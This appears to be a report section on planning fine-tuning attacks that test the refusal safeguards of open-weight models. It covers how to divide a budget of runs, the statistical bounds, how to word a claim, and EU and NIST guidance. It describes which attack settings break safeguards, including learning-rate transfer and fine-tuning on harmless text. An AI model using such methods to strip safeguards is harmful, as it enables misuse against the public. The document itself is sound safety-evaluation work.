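An evaluator could also save runs by starting with attacks that worked on other models. Learning rates seem to transfer well between safeguards on the same base model. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, the same three rates broke all nine safeguards within an average of 90 steps. But at one of these rates, the filtered model, which had a different base, was still below the 60% threshold after 510 steps. The best learning rate for ordinary safeguards may therefore be a poor choice for a model that has never learned the material.

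TamperBench offers only indirect evidence on transfer, because each model had its own attack searches. An evaluator who ran only the benchmark's most successful type of attack would have missed the strongest attack on seven of the 21 models. To test tuned defences, Hossain and colleagues found the strongest of the weakened attacks on the undefended model and chose the defence's settings to resist it. They then searched for attacks again on the defended model. The second search matters because the developer has already prepared for the first attack.

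To test transfer directly, researchers could run the ten best configurations from one model unchanged on a second model, then compare the highest score with that from a new search on the second model. No published study appears to have done this for fine-tuning attacks on safeguards. Until one does, an evaluator can start with a few configurations that succeeded on other models, but if they all fail, the evaluator still needs to run a new search on the model being tested.

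## Dividing 200 runs and stating what they show

Suppose a developer is about to release an open-weight model trained to refuse harmful requests, and an evaluator has a budget of 200 fine-tuning runs to test it. One reasonable plan is to use 42 runs for pairwise coverage, 60 for random draws, 58 for adaptive search, and 40 for repeats and expert attacks. This split illustrates how the methods fit together, but nobody appears to have tested whether it is the best one. An evaluator who knows more about the safeguard should change it.

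### Fixing the scope

Before the first run, the evaluator writes down the claim under test. Here, the developer claims that no attack within the declared limits raises the harmfulness score above 0.5 while the model keeps at least 90% of its general ability. The assumed attacker can afford 20 runs of up to 1,024 steps each, at $50 per run or $1,000 in total.

The configuration space contains the five settings from the earlier grid (learning rate, training length, adapter rank, prompt format and schedule) and three kinds of training data: harmful examples, a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, and harmless text alone. Harmless text belongs in the space because fine-tuning on it can undo a safeguard. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on text its developers had meant it to remember, the model largely recovered its score on the biosecurity exam.

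With seven learning rates, the space has 3,024 configurations. Every run also gets a new seed and a new training set from a declared pool. Before the random stage, the evaluator publishes the search distribution, which samples learning rates evenly on a logarithmic scale and gives every value of the other settings an equal chance.

### The order of the runs

| Stage | Runs | How the evaluator chooses them |
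|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 42 | An array that includes every pair of setting values |
| Random | 60 | Independent draws from the published distribution |
| Adaptive | 58 | A search that starts from the first 102 scores |
| Repeats | 15 | Five new seeds for each of the three strongest configurations |
| Expert | 25 | Five ideas from a specialist, with five runs each |

The 42-run array for five settings can also cover the kind of data. To choose the kind of data for each cell, the evaluator adds the row and column numbers, divides by three, and uses the remainder (0, 1 or 2). Every pair of values still appears at least once. Each learning rate appears in six runs, enough to show roughly at which rates attacks start to work and at which they start to ruin the model. The evaluator should shuffle the runs, because going through the array from top to bottom would start with the lowest learning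 rates.

The 60 random runs test learning rates between the seven in the array. If the highest successful rate is 1.5 times the lowest, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 60 falls in that range, compared with 35% for the seven. Only these 60 runs count towards the statistical bound. The evaluator could run them at the same time as the array, since neither stage depends on the other's results.

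An evaluator who chooses the search distribution after seeing the coverage results still gets a valid bound, but might pick a distribution that avoids the most successful attacks, even unintentionally.

The adaptive search, which includes the utility constraint, works better with 102 scores than with the usual ten random trials. The specialist works last, with the full log, because failed runs can reveal how a safeguard works. Qi and colleagues learned from failed runs in this way and found the schedule that broke TAR.

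An evaluator who only needs to know whether the claim is false should start with the specialist's strongest idea. If the specialist already suspects a particular weakness, five runs might be enough to disprove the claim and save the other 195. But a break found this way doesn't show how common successful attacks are. Doing the random runs first lets the evaluator distinguish a safeguard that almost any attack breaks from one that only a specialist can break.

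### Stopping at the first confirmed break

One successful attack refutes the developer's claim, so the evaluator stops once they have confirmed one. To confirm it without further training, they score the same attacked model on new harmful requests and more general-ability questions, and read some of its answers.

A break doesn't have to recur with a second seed, because an attacker can keep the copy of the model from the run that worked. If an attack works with one seed in six, an attacker who tries 20 seeds has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

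The leftover runs are usually more useful for testing the next version of the model. An evaluator who wants to compare two safeguards or estimate how often attacks succeed should still finish the 60 random runs.

After a repair, the test starts again with new random draws, because the developer may have trained the new version against the old ones. Each new version is also another chance to pass by luck. If 5% of random attacks succeed against each version, a single version has a 4.6% chance of surviving all 60 runs, but the chance that at least one of five versions survives is 21%. Readers therefore need to know how many versions failed before the one that passed.

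### Three imagined worlds

The alternative is to use all 200 runs on random draws. Which plan is more likely to find a break depends on how common successful attacks are. The table compares the two plans in three hypothetical cases, where 20%, 1% or 0.1% of random draws succeed.

| Share that succeeds | 200 random runs | Mixed plan, last 98 runs find nothing | Mixed plan, useful search | Mixed plan, useful search and experts |
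|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 87% | 64% | 94% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 10% | 24% | 41% |

The calculation treats the 42 coverage runs as random and assumes the repeats never succeed. In a "useful search", each run is three times as likely to succeed as a random run. A useful expert has five independent ideas, each with a 5% chance of working. These figures are invented. The gains that Lee and colleagues measured on chatbot prompts are only a loose guide, because their search had thousands of queries to learn from.

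**When 20% of runs succeed**, the choice of plan hardly matters. Fourteen random runs have a 95% chance of finding a break, and the first break takes five runs on average. The stopping rule accounts for almost all the runs saved.

**When 1% of configurations succeed**, the better plan depends on how well the adaptive search works. To match 200 random runs, the last 98 runs of the mixed plan need a 63% chance of finding at least one break. A search that triples the success rate easily achieves this. But if successful configurations are isolated and the search concentrates on an area without any, the mixed plan's chance of finding a break is up to 23 percentage points lower than that of 200 random runs.

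**When 0.1% of random runs succeed**, experts have the most to add. Random sampling alone would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Even if the adaptive search finds nothing, the mixed plan matches 200 random runs if the specialist has about a 9% chance of success overall, or 2% per idea.

The array has a clear advantage over random runs only when success depends on one particular pair of settings, which is not the case in any of these worlds.

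Random sampling gives a stronger guarantee if nothing succeeds. After 200 failed random runs, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most 1.5% of draws would succeed, and that an attacker with 20 draws would succeed at most 26% of the time. With 60 failed random runs, these limits are 4.9% and 63%. The mixed plan gives a weaker guarantee but a better chance of finding rare attacks. That is probably a good tradeoff for a release decision, because the 26% limit doesn't apply to a skilled attacker who chooses configurations deliberately.

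### What early results should change

The evaluator doesn't know the true success rate per run. Sixty failures practically rule out a rate of 20%, but they would occur 55% of the time if the rate were 1% and 94% of the time if it were 0.1%. The harmfulness scores are more informative than the number of failures, and the evaluator can use them to adjust the later stages.

The evaluator first checks whether the scores are predictable by fitting a surrogate model to the 42 coverage runs and using it to predict the 60 random ones. With 60 runs, a correlation below about 0.25 between predicted and actual scores could easily be chance. In that case, a configuration's score is little help in predicting the scores of similar ones, and perhaps 30 of the 58 adaptive runs should go to the specialist instead. If the correlation is above 0.5, the original split makes sense. The evaluator should also check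 the predictions for the highest-scoring runs separately, since a surrogate can predict which attacks will do nothing without predicting which will do best.

Many runs may ruin the model. If 18 of the 60 random runs break the utility constraint and the other 42 fail to make the model harmful, the upper limit on the success rate among usable draws is 6.9% instead of 4.9%. The adaptive search can then concentrate on gentler settings.

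If harmfulness is still rising when the longest runs end, the 1,024-step limit may be all that protects the model. The specialist could try to make the attack learn faster within the limit, and the report should warn that longer attacks would probably make the model more harmful.

If scores vary widely between seeds, such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45 for the same configuration, the evaluator should instead take some runs from the specialist and use them for more seeds and slightly different settings.

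The evaluator can't make such changes to the 60 random runs without losing the bound. If one of them crashes, the evaluator reruns the same configuration with the same seed instead of drawing a new one. Crashes may be more common at high learning rates, so replacing crashed runs could change the distribution.

### Wording the claim

| Outcome | Claim that it supports |
|---|---|
| A coverage run succeeds and testing stops | An attack within the declared limits breaks the safeguard. How common such attacks are is unknown. |
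| Three of the 60 random runs succeed | The safeguard fails against about 5% of random attacks (95% interval: 1% to 14%). |
| All 60 random runs fail, but a later run succeeds | Random attacks succeed less than 4.9% of the time, at 95% confidence, but a directed attack breaks the safeguard. |
| Only an expert attack outside the declared space succeeds | The tests found no break inside the space, but the safeguard fails against at least one attack outside it. |
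| All 200 runs fail | The tests found no break, and random attacks succeed less than 4.9% of the time, at 95% confidence. |

The last outcome is the easiest to overstate. A full statement might read: "None of 200 fine-tuning attacks raised the harmfulness score above 0.5 while the model kept 90% of its general ability. With 95% confidence, fewer than 4.9% of attacks drawn from our published distribution would do so. An attacker who draws 20 attacks this way might still have up to a 63% chance of at least one success. These figures do not apply to attackers who choose their settings in other ways."

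The 63% is an upper limit, not a forecast. If the evaluator starts out treating every success rate as equally likely, the estimated chance that an attacker with 20 draws succeeds is about 25% after 60 failures. To bring the upper limit below 50% for the same attacker, the evaluator needs 87 random runs. They could get these by moving 27 runs from the adaptive stage, but they have to decide this before testing starts.

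The other 140 failures don't lower either figure. They are a different kind of evidence, and their weight depends on how good the search and the specialist were. A report should give them separately and not write "0 successes in 200 attempts", which readers could mistake for the result of a random sample of 200.

The TL-15 rating for safes, which Qi and colleagues use as a comparison, is a good model for this wording. It means that a safe withstood an expert with tools for 15 minutes. A statement about a safeguard can likewise specify the attacker's skill, the software and data, and the number and length of runs. For example, a report could say that the safeguard "withstood a specialist with standard fine-tuning software, 1,350 harmful examples and 25 runs of up to 1,024 steps." This statement doesn't cover a different dataset or a 26th run.

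The comparison with safes is limited, though, because nobody interrupts an attacker who has downloaded a model, whereas fifteen minutes can be enough to protect a safe if an alarm brings someone to stop the burglar. A successful attacker can also publish the altered model for everyone, while a burglar opens only one safe. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the attack laborious enough. A rating in runs and steps is therefore best read as the amount of effort the safeguard withstood in testing.

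### What the report must disclose

Readers can judge a claim like this only if the report includes:

- the assumed attacker's runs, steps, batch size, hardware and data
- the configuration space, the search distribution and the date when the evaluator published them
- the number of runs in each stage, including crashed and discarded ones, and any change of plan
- the number of earlier versions of the model that failed the test
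- the harmfulness threshold, the grader and the tests of general ability
- the highest score in each stage and the spread between seeds
- the specialist's experience, hours and number of ideas
- the kinds of attack outside the scope, such as pruning and merging
- any power the developer had to edit or delay the report.

The prompts, the training examples and the settings of any successful attack belong only in the confidential version for outside reviewers.

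Tests of general ability should include harmless questions close to the dangerous subject, because a safeguard can do the most damage there and a broad exam would partly hide it. Qi and colleagues asked the second TAR model 100 ordinary biology questions, such as what microbiology is, and often got nonsense. They measured fluency with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for another language model to predict. Average perplexity was 16.4 for TAR's answers and 3.8 for the original model's.

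### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" have to assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that many smaller open-weight models don't reach. The EU's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

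Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of such pressure. It also requires developers to test their safeguards under this pressure, using methods that at least match what the relevant attackers could do.

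The more a developer's decision depends on the safeguard, the broader and deeper the tests have to be. A developer who argues, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, that a model stays below a dangerous level of capability even after fine-tuning would therefore need less evidence about refusals and more about what the model can do.

The code requires "adequate compute budgets" that allow for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, but it does not specify a number of runs. Its examples of ways to show a test is valid include large enough samples, measures of statistical power and reruns under different conditions. It also gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, including design and analysis. At one hour each, 200 runs take just over eight days on one machine, so this plan would fit within that period.

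The code does give a budget for one type of attacker, in its rules on protecting weights from theft. Those rules define an outside attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They stop applying to a model once its developer publishes the weights. An evaluator could borrow the figure for a fine-tuning attacker, but 200 failed random runs place no useful limit on what someone could achieve with that much money.

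Developers who follow the code must send the AI Office a report describing how they tested the model, how they tried to bring out its capabilities, all the relevant results and the resources their testers had. They must also keep detailed records for at least ten years. The public may see only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office could therefore find out how many attacks a developer tried even when outside researchers can't.

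Samwald and colleagues also require a safety margin that allows for tests that fail to bring out a model's full capabilities. The 63% limit would be useful for setting that margin, since it describes how much a failed search could have missed. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer can withdraw or recall the model, among other options. Recall doesn't help once people have downloaded the weights, but the code also lists holding back the weights at first and giving access in stages, which suits open-weight developers better.

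The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) mainly explains who within a company should be responsible for managing risk, rather than how to design tests. It includes computing among the resources that developers must allocate to those people.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories, and all three have released open-weight models. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not listed. Developers who don't sign must still obey the AI Act if it covers their models, but they have to show compliance in another way. The code can also be used to assess them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the code's rules on eliciting capabilities to compare eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and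 Alibaba.

### Advice from NIST and the AI institutes

Voluntary guidelines from the US AI Safety Institute at NIST come closer to the idea of an attacker budget. The second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to get the best performance they can from a model on dangerous tasks, including by fine-tuning it. If an attacker could use more effort or resources than the evaluators did, developers should account for the gap when interpreting the results.

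NIST recommends comparing the skill, resources and time of safeguard testers with those of a relevant attacker. Testers who have less than the attacker can be given more help, such as greater access to the model or an easier task. NIST also advises developers to consider attackers who have the model's weights, and to record the testers' expertise, resources, time and level of access. These recommendations don't specify a number of runs, and NIST acknowledges that some organizations may be unable to simulate an attacker's resources accurately. The guidelines were still a draft, according to a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024).

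*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 overview of open-weight risks, also covers tampering tests, among other methods.

Regulators could set a minimum ratio of test runs to attacker runs instead of a fixed number of test runs. A fixed number would suit some models badly and would go out of date as attacks get cheaper. For example, regulators could require enough random runs that, if all of them fail, the assumed attacker's chance of success is below 50% at 95% confidence. That takes about 4.3 test runs per attacker run. The developer would still have to justify assuming 20 attacker runs and its choice of search distribution, and a regulator could challenge both.
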